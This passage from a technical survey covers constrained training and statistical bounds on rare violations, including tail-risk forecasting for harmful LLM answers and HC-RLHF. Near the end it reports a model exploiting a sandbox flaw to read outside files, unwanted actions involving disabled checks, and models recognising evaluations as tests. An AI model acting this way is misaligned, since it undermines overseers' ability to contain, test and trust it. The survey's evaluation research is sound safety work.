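In this table, the model with separate multipliers is about as safe as the stricter average-constraint model, and its win rate is 3.8 points higher. The SafeDPO baseline, which trains directly on labeled preferences, did worse on both safety and win rate. Its safest version refused 74.7 percent of the unsafe prompts and had a win rate of 15.7 percent.

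Another table in the paper, which includes the spread of the results, gives a harmless share of 96 ± 2 percent with separate multipliers and 78 ± 30 percent with the stricter average constraint. Separate multipliers may therefore also make training more dependable. These figures need some caution, however, because the stricter average-constraint model's divergence from the starting model is 0.17 in one table and 5 in the other.

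Relaxation with the squared penalty allowed violations on far more than a few outliers. The model failed to refuse 27 percent of the unsafe prompts at β = 20 and 79 percent at β = 5. This is consistent with the small example, where a weak squared penalty let every case exceed its limit.

### Choosing when to use a tool

In the second task, a model could call a tool, ask for missing information, say that it could not help, or answer directly. Answering directly was always wrong in this test and counted as a hallucination. The training data contained 4,500 examples that called for a tool, 3,000 that called for asking for missing information, and 3,000 that called for saying that the model could not help. For each example, the constraints required a high enough probability for the right behavior and a low enough one for the wrong behavior.

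The results below are averages over three training runs of Llama-3.2-1B. The first three columns give F1 scores, which combine how often the model recognizes a category with how often it is right when it chooses that category. CPO and SimPO are standard methods for training on preferences.

| Method | Call a tool | Ask a question | Unable to help | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average constraint | 77.1 | 60.2 | 87.1 | 71.7% |
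| CPO | 80.8 | 72.9 | 86.7 | 76.8% |
| SimPO | 78.0 | 72.3 | 76.7 | 79.1% |
| Separate multipliers | 79.3 | 77.2 | 79.1 | 79.5% |
| Relaxed | 79.6 | 76.9 | 80.0 | 80.0% |

The average constraint gave the best score in one category and the worst in another. Its score for asking questions also varied by 12 points between runs, compared with 0.3 for separate multipliers. CPO had the highest mean F1 score, 80.1 against 78.5, so the advantage of separate multipliers on this model is more even performance. All the trained models mostly avoided direct answers, which the original model had given 52 percent of the time.

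On a second model, xLAM-2-1b, separate multipliers also had a higher mean F1 score than the average constraint and all the preference methods. They scored 83.5, or 83.8 with relaxation, compared with 82.0 for the average constraint.

### Ranking shorter passages first

The third task was to rank ten passages, only one of them correct, for a search query. Short passages save money when a system passes search results to a language model, so the objective favored them. The constraint required the correct passage to score higher than every wrong one by a fixed margin. Training used about 50,000 queries.

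| Method | Correct passage in top three | Mean reciprocal rank | Mean length of top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only for relevance | 90.6% | 0.740 | 73.6 tokens |
| Average constraint, margin 100 | 81.2% | 0.637 | 64.2 tokens |
| Separate multipliers, margin 3 | 90.3% | 0.743 | 67.0 tokens |
| Separate multipliers, margin 1 | 88.3% | 0.727 | 62.1 tokens |
| Relaxed, β = 10 | 84.6% | 0.706 | 58.8 tokens |

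Mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the position of the correct passage, so a perfect score is 1. With a margin of 3, separate multipliers shortened the top three passages by 9 percent with almost no loss of relevance. The average-constraint model produced passages of similar length but missed the correct one about twice as often.

In the average-constraint model, training compensated for violations on hard queries by widening the margin on easy ones. The model had 155 units of slack on average, but the worst 5 percent of cases violated the constraint by an average of 145 units.

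The tails reported earlier were 120 for the average constraint and 2.4 for separate multipliers. Part of that gap probably comes from the scale of the scores, because the average-constraint runs required margins of 50 to 100 and the separate-multiplier runs required margins of 1 or 3. Separate multipliers still do better on the ranking measures, which do not depend on that scale.

### How much the multipliers contribute

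Hounie and colleagues also compared the ordinary and augmented Lagrangians on the ranking task, using separate multipliers in both. The best mean reciprocal rank was 0.711 with the ordinary version and 0.743 with the augmented one. When they reduced the step size for the multipliers from 1 to 0.001, the ordinary version's score fell to 0.488. The augmented version's score stayed between 0.724 and 0.743 for step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1.

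The small number of updates probably explains this. An example's multiplier changes only when the example appears in a batch, so ten passes through the data gave each multiplier about ten updates. At a step size of 0.001, an example that exceeded its limit by 10 every time would end with a multiplier of 0.1. In the augmented version with α = 1, the same violation has a weight of 20 from the start.

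So at the smallest step size, the augmented method was nearly a fixed squared penalty on each example's violation, and it still worked well. In the refusal experiment, which used α = 1,000 and a step size of 1, even a multiplier of 5 would move the point at which the penalty begins by only 0.0025. Much of the benefit may come from squaring the positive part for each example, and less from the learned multipliers. The experiments do not separate the two effects, because the fixed-penalty baseline gave every example the same weight, including those with slack.

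The choice of α affected length more than relevance. As α increased from 1 to 1,000, the mean reciprocal rank hardly changed, but the average length of the top three passages rose from 67.0 to 73.3 tokens, which is almost the average with no preference for short passages.

Separate multipliers can also fail to improve results on new data. When Hounie and colleagues first trained the refusal model on a different data set, PKU-SafeRLHF-30k, its constraint values improved on the training examples but stayed almost the same on test examples. In another experiment, on general preference data, their method ranked 5 percent more training pairs correctly than SimPO, but both methods ranked the same number of test pairs correctly.

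### Learning the multipliers as a function of the input

A list of multipliers covers only the training examples. In *Learning Samples Importance*, Boero and colleagues replace the list with a second neural network that takes an example and returns its multiplier. Training adjusts this network to raise the Lagrangian and the main model to lower it.

They prove a bound on the average violation of the resulting model on new data. With high probability,

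E[[g]+] ≤ √((2L²/μ) · (Δ + ζ₀ + L(1 + Γ)ν)) + √(2L³(1 + Γ)ν/μ) + ζ,

where Δ = B · κ + ζ₀ + Γ · ζ. The symbols have these meanings:

- κ is the average error of the multiplier network's best approximation to the optimal multipliers.
- ν measures how far the set of possible models is from being convex.
- ζ₀ and ζ are the sampling errors for the objective and the constraint, which shrink with more data.
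- Γ is the cap on the multipliers, and B is the largest possible loss.
- L limits how fast the losses change with the model's output, and μ measures how strongly the objective curves upward.

If every error except κ is zero and L, μ and B are all 1, the bound is √(2κ). An approximation error κ of 0.02 then gives a bound of 0.2 on the average violation. Reducing the bound to 0.02 would require a κ one hundred times smaller. Since B is 1, a bound of 0.2 is weak. The theorem is more useful for showing which errors matter than for certifying a particular model.

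The multiplier network worked about as well as separate multipliers when a language model had to forget certain examples. Both methods met the forgetting constraint on essentially all of those examples. On the data the model was supposed to retain, its divergence from the original model was 0.084 with the network and 0.106 with separate multipliers.

It did less well on the small power grid described earlier. Its mean violation was 2.70 percent, compared with 0.49 percent for Dual-P, which has separate multipliers. Its electricity cost 3.63 percent less than the reference solution's, probably because it broke the operating limits. Boero and colleagues call the result competitive, but an operator would probably prefer Dual-P, even though Dual-P's worst violation was larger, at 19.94 percent compared with 15.80 percent.

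The network's main advantage is that it can assign multipliers to new examples. Boero and colleagues compared its predicted multipliers with ones they computed separately. In the table below, a constraint is active if it restricts the model. The third column gives the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen active constraint above a randomly chosen inactive one, so guessing would score 0.5.

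| Task | Active constraints | Active ranked above inactive | Rank correlation of all multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.47% | 0.923 | 0.277 |
| Power grid | 5.13% | 0.877 | 0.324 |
| Agent workflows | 54.08% | 0.935 | 0.211 |
| Forgetting | 80.00% | 0.713 | −0.048 |

The predictions identify active constraints well in three of the four tasks but are much worse at ranking all the multipliers. For forgetting, the ranking is no better than chance.

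Boero and colleagues also used handwritten digits to test whether large predicted multipliers identify demanding examples. They added groups of new examples to the constraints and solved the problem again. The objective worsened more for groups with a higher average predicted multiplier, while random groups all had nearly the same effect. One image with a large multiplier was a seven that looked like a one. A designer could use these predictions to choose which new labeled examples to inspect first, since those with large predicted multipliers will include both hard cases and wrong labels.

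### What the theory assumes

The guarantees for everywhere learning rest on several assumptions, some of which are hard to check for a neural network.

- The average losses on the training data must be close to the true averages for all possible models at once.
- Optimal multipliers must exist and have an upper limit. This fails in the earlier problem with θ ≤ x, where all the weight falls on a single input. Clipping enforces the limit, but the guarantee then applies to the relaxed problem.
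- The losses must be bounded, convex in the model's output and free of sudden jumps, and the objective must curve upward at least a certain amount. Log-probability losses are bounded only if the model's probabilities stay away from zero.
- The set of possible models must be nearly convex, meaning that some model in it closely matches any mixture of other models' outputs. Large neural networks are more likely to satisfy this than small ones.
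- The bound on E[[g]+] also requires some model to meet every constraint with room to spare. Contradictory labels rule this out.

The proofs do not require the losses to be convex in the network's parameters, which would be an unrealistic assumption. For models that are not exactly convex, however, *Everywhere Learning* guarantees only that at least one model that minimizes the Lagrangian is nearly optimal and rarely breaks the limit, and training might find a different minimizer.

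Boero and colleagues suggest a partial check: multiply each example's multiplier by its slack, then average the results. This average is zero at an exact solution, because an example with slack should have a multiplier of zero. If a tenth of the examples had multipliers of 2 and slack of 0.1, the average would be 0.02, and the guarantee on the objective could be looser by up to that amount.

Hounie and colleagues need weaker assumptions for the relaxed problem with an augmented Lagrangian. They prove that the duality gap on the training set is zero if the objective has a lower bound, the parameters stay within a bounded, closed set, and the losses are bounded and change continuously with the parameters. No model has to meet the original constraints, because the allowances can always be large enough to cover any violation. But reaching the solution still requires minimizing the augmented Lagrangian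 almost exactly, and a single gradient step per update does not ensure that.

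## Estimating rare violations from a finite test

After training, a designer has to measure the remaining violations on a finite number of new inputs. A modest test usually gives a good estimate of the average of g. The worst case is much harder to estimate, because the inputs with the largest violations may never appear in the test.

### Averages and worst cases

Suppose a tester draws n prompts independently at random from the running example. The hundred scores have a standard deviation of 4.4, so the average of the n drawn scores has a standard error of 4.4/√n and a 95 percent margin of error of about twice that. Each draw has a 1 in 100 chance of picking the worst prompt, so all n draws miss it with probability 0.99^n.

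| Draws | 95% margin for the average | Probability of missing the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±1.2 | 0.61 |
| 300 | ±0.5 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | ±0.3 | 0.00004 |

If the worst prompt came up only once in 10,000 draws, missing it would hardly affect the estimated average. But a test of 300 draws would miss it 97 percent of the time, and the estimated worst case would then be 3 instead of 40. In general, if no violation exceeds B, missing cases with a total probability of p changes the average violation by at most about pB, while the error in the worst case can be large even when p is small.

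Even the margin of error for the average can be too small. If 50 draws include four violations of 3 and nothing worse, the estimated average is −1.60, plus or minus 0.38. The true average of −1.13 is outside that range because the tester calculates the margin from the same draws that missed the worst prompt.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose n independent tests show no violation at all. If the true violation rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5 percent:

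(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. Whatever the true rate is, a test will show no violations and give a bound below that rate at most 5 percent of the time.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to safety benchmarks. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 harmful prompts, so a test with no violations puts an upper bound of 0.57 percent on the violation rate. That bound is useful for common failures, but the earlier case of one tolerable event in 10 million uses would require 30 million tests with no violations.

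Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind about a model's harm rate. When the choice is between 1 percent and 0.5 percent, 138 clean prompts double the odds in favor of the lower rate, and 458 multiply them by ten. When the choice is between 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent, even 520 clean prompts only multiply the odds of the higher rate by 0.77. One harmful answer among the 520 would instead multiply them by 1.54.

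For very rare harms, a test that better distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones can help more than a larger test. Kaur considers a red-teaming campaign, in which people or programs search for failures, that would succeed against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. An unsuccessful campaign would be as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts in the 0.1 percent example. These success rates are invented, and estimating real ones would require models already known to be safe or unsafe.

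The 3/n bound assumes that the prompts are drawn independently from the same distribution as real use. If the 520 prompts were 52 requests, each worded ten ways, and all ten versions always passed or failed together, the test would contain only 52 independent trials. The exact bound, which 3/n approximates, would then be 5.6 percent.

A single violation raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. A developer who fixes the failure needs new prompts to claim the 3/n bound again, because the original prompts have now influenced the model.

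When a test does find failures, the tester may also want to know how likely the next input is to reveal a new one. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on this probability, called the "missing mass", and a rule for stopping once it is low enough that limits the chance of stopping too early. The classical Good-Turing estimate is simpler. It divides the number of failures seen exactly once by the number of inputs tested. If six different failures had each appeared once in 300 inputs, the next input would have about a 2 percent chance of revealing a new one.

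### Probably approximately correct constrained learning

Training has the same limitation as testing, since it can impose a constraint only on the examples it has. Chamon and Ribeiro define what training can still guarantee by extending "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard concept for training without constraints, to "probably approximately correct constrained" learning. Given enough samples, training must, with high probability, return a model that is approximately optimal and approximately meets its constraints.

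For per-instance constraints, Boero and colleagues write the second condition as

P(g ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε.

"Probably" allows for an unlucky training sample, and "approximately" allows for an error rate of up to ε. More samples can make ε smaller, but the definition requires it to be above zero, so the guarantee is a chance constraint.

The two papers define approximate optimality differently. Chamon and Ribeiro require the objective to be not much worse than the best possible value under the constraint. Boero and colleagues also require it to be not much better, because a model can beat that value only by breaking the constraint somewhere.

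### Why the error can shrink very slowly

The earlier problem of minimizing (θ − 1)² subject to θ ≤ x for almost every x shows why this matters. The right answer is θ = 0, with an objective of 1. Given N random values of x, training sets θ to the smallest one. The objective is then (1 − θ)², which is too good by

1 − (1 − θ)² = 2θ − θ².

This error depends on how close the smallest sample is to zero. If x is uniform, the smallest of N samples is typically about 1/N, so the error is about 2/N.

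If the probability of a value below x is instead e^(1 − 1/x), small values are much rarer. Values below 0.1 occur about once in 8,100 draws, and values below 0.05 about once in 180 million. The smallest of N samples is typically about 1/(1 + ln N), so the error shrinks only like 1/log N.

| Training samples | θ, uniform x | Error | θ, small x very rare | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
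| 1 million | 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 0.067 | 0.13 |
| 1 trillion | 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 0.035 | 0.069 |

To halve the error in the last column, the designer has to roughly square the number of samples.

The violation rate does not have this problem. The chance that all N samples fall above the lowest fraction p of inputs is (1 − p)^N, as in a clean test. So with 95 percent confidence, at most about 3/N of new inputs fall below θ, for either distribution. But an input near zero breaks the limit by nearly θ. After a million samples, about one input in a million breaks the limit in both cases, by at most 0.000001 for the uniform distribution and by up to 0.067 for the other distribution.

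Boero and colleagues attribute the slow rate to the multipliers, which put all their weight at x = 0, where there is almost no data. Capping the multipliers restores a faster rate, but only for the relaxed problem.

For a neural network, the bound on the violation rate is more complicated than 3/N, because a large model can fit its training examples and still fail on others. A test on new inputs avoids this problem because the model is fixed before the test begins, so the 3/n bound applies however complex the model is.

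### Separating the risk of a query from one answer

A tester can estimate violations worse than any in the test only by assuming that they follow a pattern visible in the milder ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) looks for such a pattern in the risks of individual queries, where a query's risk is the probability that the model's answer to it will be harmful. A single answer shows only whether the model failed that time, while the risk, a number between 0 and 1, can also show that a query came close to causing a failure.

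Suppose two models each give one harmful answer per thousand queries on average. With the first model, every query has a 0.001 chance of getting a harmful answer. With the second, one query in a thousand always gets a harmful answer and the rest never do. A test that draws random queries and takes one answer to each cannot distinguish the two models. But an attacker who finds one of the queries that always gets a harmful answer from the second model can reuse it and succeed every time, while no query works reliably on the first.

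Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities for a large number of queries:

- the highest risk of any query
- the share of queries whose risk exceeds a threshold
- the probability of at least one harmful answer if the model answers each query once

The third can be high even when the first is low, because small risks add up over many queries.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

To forecast the highest risk among n queries from a smaller test, Jones and colleagues proceed as follows:

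1. Estimate the risk p of each test query.
2. Convert each risk to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. For each of the ten highest scores, record the share of test queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of this share against the score.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, read off the score and convert it back to a risk.

Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives a line on which one query in 100 scores −2 or more, and one in 1,000 scores −1.5 or more. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then adds 0.5 to the highest score.

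| Share of queries | Score | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |

The riskiest query in the test would produce a harmful answer about once in 90 attempts, while the riskiest of 100,000 queries would do so about once in five attempts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the highest values in large samples. For a wide range of distributions, these values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, for which the line is nearly straight at high scores.

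They tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 queries per substance written by a language model. In most of these experiments, the risk of a query was the probability that the model would respond with one particular harmful sentence. They could calculate this probability with a single run of the model. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. In a separate experiment, they used 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that set up a model for an application. For each prompt, they measured how likely the model was to choose a misaligned action, such as resisting shutdown, in a multiple-choice question.

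The table shows average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of 10. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk, harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, harmful keyword | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Probability of at least one harmful sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
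| Highest risk, misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, but the risks were so small that the absolute errors stayed below 0.02. Larger tests reduced the error in the highest risk for 10,000 queries from a factor of about 140 with 100 test queries to about 20 with 1,000. The forecast was too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the baseline.

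The probability of one sentence doesn't include other wordings of the same instructions. Jones and colleagues therefore also sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The average error in the highest risk was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5, but these forecasts covered at most 10,000 queries and so involved less extrapolation.

### Where the forecast fails

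The line depends on only ten queries, so chance differences between tests can change it considerably. The forecast also assumes that queries in use come from the same distribution as those in the test, which is false when attackers adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, while forecasting from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones covers six orders of magnitude.

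In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found that the same method can be badly wrong on real prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one of the worse cases, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest risk among another 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

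They trace the error to three main sources:

- **Chance.** The ten highest scores vary from test to test. With the usual way of estimating the shares, this tends to make the forecast too high.
- **A curved tail.** If the highest scores do not follow a straight line, the forecast can be too high or too low.
- **A missing kind of input.** If a rare, risky kind of query is absent from the test, the forecast tends to be too low.

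The running example shows the last of these. A test that misses the worst prompt contains only scores of −2 and 3. These scores give no sign that another prompt would score 40, so fitting the line differently would not help.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose fine-tuning the model to make the forecast more accurate, repeatedly splitting a large set of inputs into a small test and a large simulated deployment. This reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model had to protect a password. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version reduced it by a factor of 3.2. They warn that a model trained against a risk score might lower the score without becoming safer, so the tester should also use measurements that were not used in training.

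### Measuring small risks with an unsafe version of the model

The forecast requires the risk of each test query, which can take many samples to measure. If a query produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, there is a 95 percent chance that 500 samples will contain no harmful answers.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed how common such small risks are by sending 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five small models. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0 and 27.1 percent.

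To estimate these risks with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to weaken its tendency to refuse, and sample answers from this unsafe version. Each harmful answer then counts with the weight

(probability under the original model) / (probability under the unsafe version).

Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each harmful answer is 2,000 times less likely under the original model. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 1/2,000, or 0.0005, so the original model's estimated risk of giving a harmful answer is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or one in 10,000.

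The estimate is correct on average, but it varies widely if the two versions behave very differently. Angell and colleagues therefore search for settings that keep the versions' behavior similar. One option is to use the unsafe version only for the first few tokens and let the original model finish the answer. With 500 to 1,000 samples per request, their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples.

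That comparison cannot check the smallest estimates. If the risk is one in 10,000, then 10,000 samples contain only one harmful answer on average, and the comparison left out requests whose samples contained none. The paper still reports an estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request, which ordinary sampling could not confirm.

Small changes in wording also had large effects on the estimated risk. Another model rewrote each of 309 requests 25 times, without trying to make them more effective. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated risk on Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in 8 million to 28 percent with the worst rewrite. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low for other wordings.

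To predict the risks of new queries, Angell and colleagues use the distribution of risks in the test without fitting a tail. The probability that at least one of n new queries has a risk above τ is

1 − (share of test queries with risk at most τ)^n.

If one test query in 2,000 has a risk above 0.5, there is a 39 percent probability that at least one of 1,000 new queries will too. But if no test query has a risk above 0.5, the formula gives a probability of zero, however many new queries there are. Jones and colleagues use their line to predict queries riskier than any in the test, which the formula cannot do.

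The predictions were accurate when Angell and colleagues randomly assigned 30 percent of the 7,725 rewrites to the test and the rest to the simulated deployment. Each request had 25 rewrites, so nearly every request appeared in both parts. The result therefore shows that the method can predict risks for new wordings of familiar requests, but not that it can do so for new kinds of request.

The method also requires access to the model's weights and relies on another model to judge harm. The experiments did not cover models that reason before answering, or multi-turn conversations. A tester who has the weights can combine the two approaches, using importance sampling to estimate the risks and the fitted line to extrapolate them to a larger number of queries.

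### What a test report should state

Suppose 300 draws from the running example happen to match the true proportions exactly. The report could contain these entries:

| What to state | Entry |
|---|---|
| Mean of g | −1.13, with a 95% margin of 0.50 |
| Violation rate | 30 of 300, or 10%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 14% |
| Norm or CVaR | 2-norm of 4.1; average of 6.7 over the worst tenth |
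| Worst cases | one prompt at 40, drawn three times; then violations of 3 |
| Results by group | the same measures for each language, topic or type of user |
| Answers per input | one per draw |
| Choice of inputs | random, with all 100 prompts equally likely |

Each group needs its own sample size, because small groups give weak bounds. If a test includes 20 prompts in some language and finds no violations, the violation rate in that language could still be as high as 14 percent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 shows why results should be broken down by group. In multi-turn conversations, the model did better than its predecessor on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations.

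The meaning of a zero violation count depends on the number of answers per input. Thirty violation-free answers to one prompt put an upper bound of about 10 percent on that prompt's violation rate, but give almost no information about other prompts. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that developers count in different ways. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and a report on Google's Gemini allowed between 5 and 30 attempts per challenge. The paper also notes that a reported 0 percent may not mean zero events if the report does not give the number of tests or explain its rounding.

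The choice of inputs determines which violation rate a test measures. Testers can estimate the rate in ordinary use from a random sample of user requests. Prompts that attackers have selected because they work are better for finding the worst cases, but they cannot be used to estimate that rate.

The same list helps in reading a single published rate. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that certain unwanted actions by its model Claude Mythos 5.1, some involving disabled checks, occurred in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions". The model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. The violation rate does not determine the average severity or the worst case. It allows for almost 100 such completions per million, and all of them could come from one kind of task.

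The rate is also per completion, and an agent may need hundreds of completions to finish a job. If each completion had an independent 0.01 percent chance of a violation, about 5 percent of jobs with 500 completions would include at least one. If the monitoring missed any violations, the true rate would be higher than the measured one.

Anthropic describes one severe type of event separately. An outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, to read files outside, though Anthropic rated this incident low severity. Such an event would hardly change the overall rate, so a report should describe the worst cases individually.

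All of these measures assume that the model behaves in the test as it does in use, which may not be true of a model that recognizes tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts, a judge concluded from the model's internal activity that it had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

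Suppose a model recognizes a random 43 percent of tests as tests and never breaks the limit in those. If 1,000 tests showed no violations, only about 570 of them would be informative, and the upper bound on the violation rate would rise from 0.3 percent to about 0.53 percent. If the model instead recognized every test that could reveal a dangerous violation, even a million tests without a violation would not bound the rate in use.

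## Guarantees by statistical test and by construction

A test report describes a finished model, and someone still has to decide whether to use it. A designer can build that decision into the training procedure, so that it returns a model only if the model passes a test. For some rules, the designer can go further and make violations impossible. The methods differ in what they guarantee and in what the stated probability refers to:

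| Method | What stays within the limit | What the probability refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Safety test on held-out prompts | the model's average cost | the data for training and testing |
| Calibrated training constraint | the average of g | the training data, for large samples |
| Conformal prediction | the share of wrong prediction ranges | the data and the new input together |
| Rules enforced by a solver | every output, for inputs in a stated range | no probability involved |
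| Output mask | every output | no probability involved |
| Risk limit at run time | the violation rate for one input | the sampled answers to that input |

### Returning a model only if it passes

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* adds a test to Safe RLHF and calls the result HC-RLHF. It follows the Seldonian framework, which Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2019 for algorithms that must satisfy

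P(average cost of the returned model ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here δ is the acceptable chance that the procedure returns an unsafe model, not a tolerated violation rate. The procedure has four steps:

1. **Split the prompts.** One part is for training and the other for the final test.
2. **Train with a margin.** The average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must be at most τ. This makes the model more likely to pass the test.
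3. **Compute an upper bound.** The model answers the m held-out prompts and the cost model scores the answers. The bound is the mean score plus t · s/√m, where s is the standard deviation and t is about 1.65 for δ = 5 percent and a large m.
4. **Return the model or nothing.** If the bound is at most τ, the procedure returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model.

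Suppose we apply this test to the model in the running example with τ = 0, and 300 held-out draws match the true proportions. The bound is −0.71, so the procedure returns the model. The guarantee covers only the average cost, though, and one of the model's answers has a violation of 40.

A designer could instead test the pass/fail score described earlier, whose average is the violation rate. The upper bound on that rate would be about 13 percent, so with a limit of 5 percent the procedure would return nothing.

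The probability refers to repeated runs of the whole procedure with new data. It is not the share of returned models that are safe, because a run that returns nothing also counts as safe. Suppose training produced a slightly unsafe model in each of 100 runs. With δ at 5 percent, up to five would be expected to pass the test by chance, and any model returned would be unsafe.

The bound also assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which can fail badly when severe violations are rare. If the worst violation in the running example were 200 instead of 40, the average would be 0.47 and the model should fail. But a test of 100 random prompts misses the worst prompt 37 percent of the time, and the model then passes easily. The paper also gives a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't assume normality but requires a known range for the costs. In the original example,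 with costs known to lie between −2 and 40, a typical sample would need about 2,070 draws to pass this version, compared with 43 for the first.

In the main check of the guarantee, 30 runs with a small model and δ = 10 percent produced no unsafe models. If the runs had been independent, the bound for clean tests would put the failure rate below about 9.5 percent, but they resampled the same data. Every candidate passed its safety test, so the experiment did not show whether the test would reject an unsafe model.

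A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at five cost limits, with one run each. Both met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answer more helpful than Safe RLHF's 55 times and less helpful 30 times. It judged HC-RLHF's answer more harmless 46 times and less harmless 29 times.

A more basic problem is that HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons, without the safe and unsafe labels that set the zero point in Safe RLHF. The test can still show that the average score is below the limit of zero, but nothing in the training ensures that zero separates safe answers from harmful ones.

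### Calibrating a constraint during training

The margin in step 2 is necessary because a model that only just meets a limit on its training data will often exceed it on new data. In *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees*, Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2023) prove that, for large samples, this happens about half the time.

For example, in the small problem with an average limit, training sets θ to the average of the sampled values of x. In half of all samples, this average is above the true average of 0.5, so θ breaks the true constraint.

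A margin of z · s/√n corrects this, where s is the standard deviation of g and z is 1.645 for 95 percent confidence. With 1,000 samples of x, the margin is 0.015, which lowers the typical θ from 0.5 to 0.485 and raises the objective from 0.25 to about 0.265.

Xue and colleagues obtain the margin by reweighting the data. They require the average of g to stay at or below zero for every set of weights close to equal, which amounts to limiting the earlier auditor to small changes in the weights. For large samples, the largest such average is the ordinary average plus the margin. This method works with standard training methods, and the designer does not have to estimate s separately.

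As the sample grows, the probability of meeting the true constraint approaches exactly 95 percent. A higher probability would require a larger margin than necessary and worsen the objective. But the proof assumes smooth functions and a single best solution, and neural networks usually have many equally good solutions. A separate test like HC-RLHF's is safer for neural networks because it does not depend on how training went. Both methods limit only an expected value.

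### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a range around a model's prediction so that the range contains the true value at a stated rate. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. With records from past patients, the simplest version works like this:

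1. Train a model on some of the patients.
2. Measure the size of the model's error for each of 99 other patients.
3. Sort these errors and take the 95th smallest.
4. For a new patient, report the model's prediction plus or minus that error.

If the new patient comes from the same population, their error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list, so it is among the smallest 95 with a probability of at least 95 percent. This guarantee holds for any model and any distribution of outcomes, though a poor model makes the ranges wider.

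The 95 percent is an average over patients. Bian and Barber (2023) point out in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* that it is also an average over possible data sets, so an unlucky set of 99 patients can give a lower rate. Barber and colleagues note that the ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25. If those patients made up 4 percent of the total and the ranges were right for 99 percent of everyone else, the average would still be just over 95 percent.

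This is an expected constraint in which the score g is 0.95 for a miss and −0.05 for a correct range. The stricter requirement, E[g | x] ≤ 0, is that the range be correct at least 95 percent of the time for each kind of patient separately.

### Why no method can cover every input

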